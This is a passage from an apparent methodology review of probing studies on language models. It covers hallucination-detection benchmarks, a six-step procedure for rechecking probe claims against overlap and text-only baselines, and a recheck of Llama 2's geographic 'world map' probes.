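*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 ways to detect hallucinations on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. Among these four, a text-similarity measure that doesn't use the model had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It performed at chance on the two datasets without answers in the prompt.

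Most detectors were near chance on those two datasets as well. One exception was SAPLMA, a 2023 probe on the model's last layer, which had an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, no method scored above 0.57.

Both the positive and the negative results need some caution. The similarity measure compares answers with the reference answer, so it doesn't show that a classifier could recognise false answers from their wording alone. The failure on RAGTruth may also be due to a lack of data, since the study used only 500 examples and trained on 80% of them. The probes in *Grounding Probes* had AUROCs above 0.74 on the same benchmark.

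*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check the result. They should first check whether answers to the same question appear in both the training and test data, and how well a classifier trained only on the answer text does on the same split.

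### How to recheck a paper

The first three steps of a recheck require only the inputs, labels and train/test split, so they can be done without access to the model.

1. **State the claim and what would count against it.** "The model represents where places are" and "the model has a map of New York" need different tests. Choose the smallest lead over the baseline that would support the claim before looking at any new scores.
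2. **Count the overlap.** Start with exact copies of the input, then count the item most closely tied to the label, such as the word, person, question or country. Report the share of test examples whose item occurs in training, and the accuracy of a table that returns each item's most frequent training label.
3. **Run a text-only baseline** on the original split. If it matches the published probe, the score alone cannot support the claim.
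4. **Reproduce one published score.** This requires the model, or its stored activations, and the probe's settings. If the score does not match, later differences may only reflect a different setup.
5. **Test the original probe on new items.** Select them by item and not by whether a lookup gets the label right. Report familiar items with unfamiliar labels separately, since a memorizing probe will always fail on them.
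6. **Retrain with a group split**, and run the baselines and an untrained encoder on the same split.

The result counts against the claim if the probe does not clearly beat the strongest baseline on new items. A lower score on those items is not enough by itself, because they may be harder for any method. The number of new items also matters, since filtering can leave very few. In the Penn Treebank test set, it left only about 1,600 of 56,684 words.

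### The recheck applied to Llama 2's map

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names and described the result as evidence for "the basic ingredients of a world model". They released the names, coordinates and split. Garg confirmed that the released text matched the model's input in all 186,669 rows of the six datasets, and reproduced one of the New York scores almost exactly (0.218 compared with 0.219). Barenholtz obtained an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.87 for places worldwide with Llama 2 7B, compared with the published 0.88.

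Overlap between the training and test sets is best counted by country, because the test places are new but most of their countries also appear in training. A predictor that is given each place's country and returns the average coordinates of that country's training places has an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe could therefore produce the published score by identifying each place's country and memorizing where that country is.

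A better test of a map is whether the probe places towns correctly within a country. Barenholtz measured this as the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average. The table gives latitude first, then longitude. Each entity vector is a static vector for a whole Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have different vectors.

| Representation | *R*<sup>2</sup> | Correlation within countries | Median error |
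|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia on *R*<sup>2</sup>, but their typical error is twice as large, so *R*<sup>2</sup> alone makes them look more alike than they are. Llama 2 is the most precise by every measure. The language models' longer vectors don't explain this, because reducing Llama's to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, hardly changed its scores.

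Barenholtz concludes that every representation orders places poorly within countries, but the same study contains stronger evidence for Llama 2. After everything that linearly predicts the country was removed from Llama 2's activations, a newly trained probe still ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Removing the information that the static vectors also contain lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain some local geography that neither the country nor those static vectors account for.

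In the strictest split, Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, and every probe did worse than predicting the held-out places' average position. This is weaker evidence against an encoded map than it seems, because a linear probe trained without South America has to extrapolate to coordinates far from most of its training data. Holding out one country at a time would be fairer, because most countries have neighbours that would stay in the training set.

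The results support a modest version of the claim, that Llama 2's activations predict a place's location more accurately than the spelling of its name or static vectors do, and that they contain some geography within countries. But recognising the country could account for most of the published *R*<sup>2</sup>. The claim fails for New York City, where the smaller model's probe does worse than a spelling-only baseline and the largest model's probe beats that baseline by 0.03, which is within sampling error.
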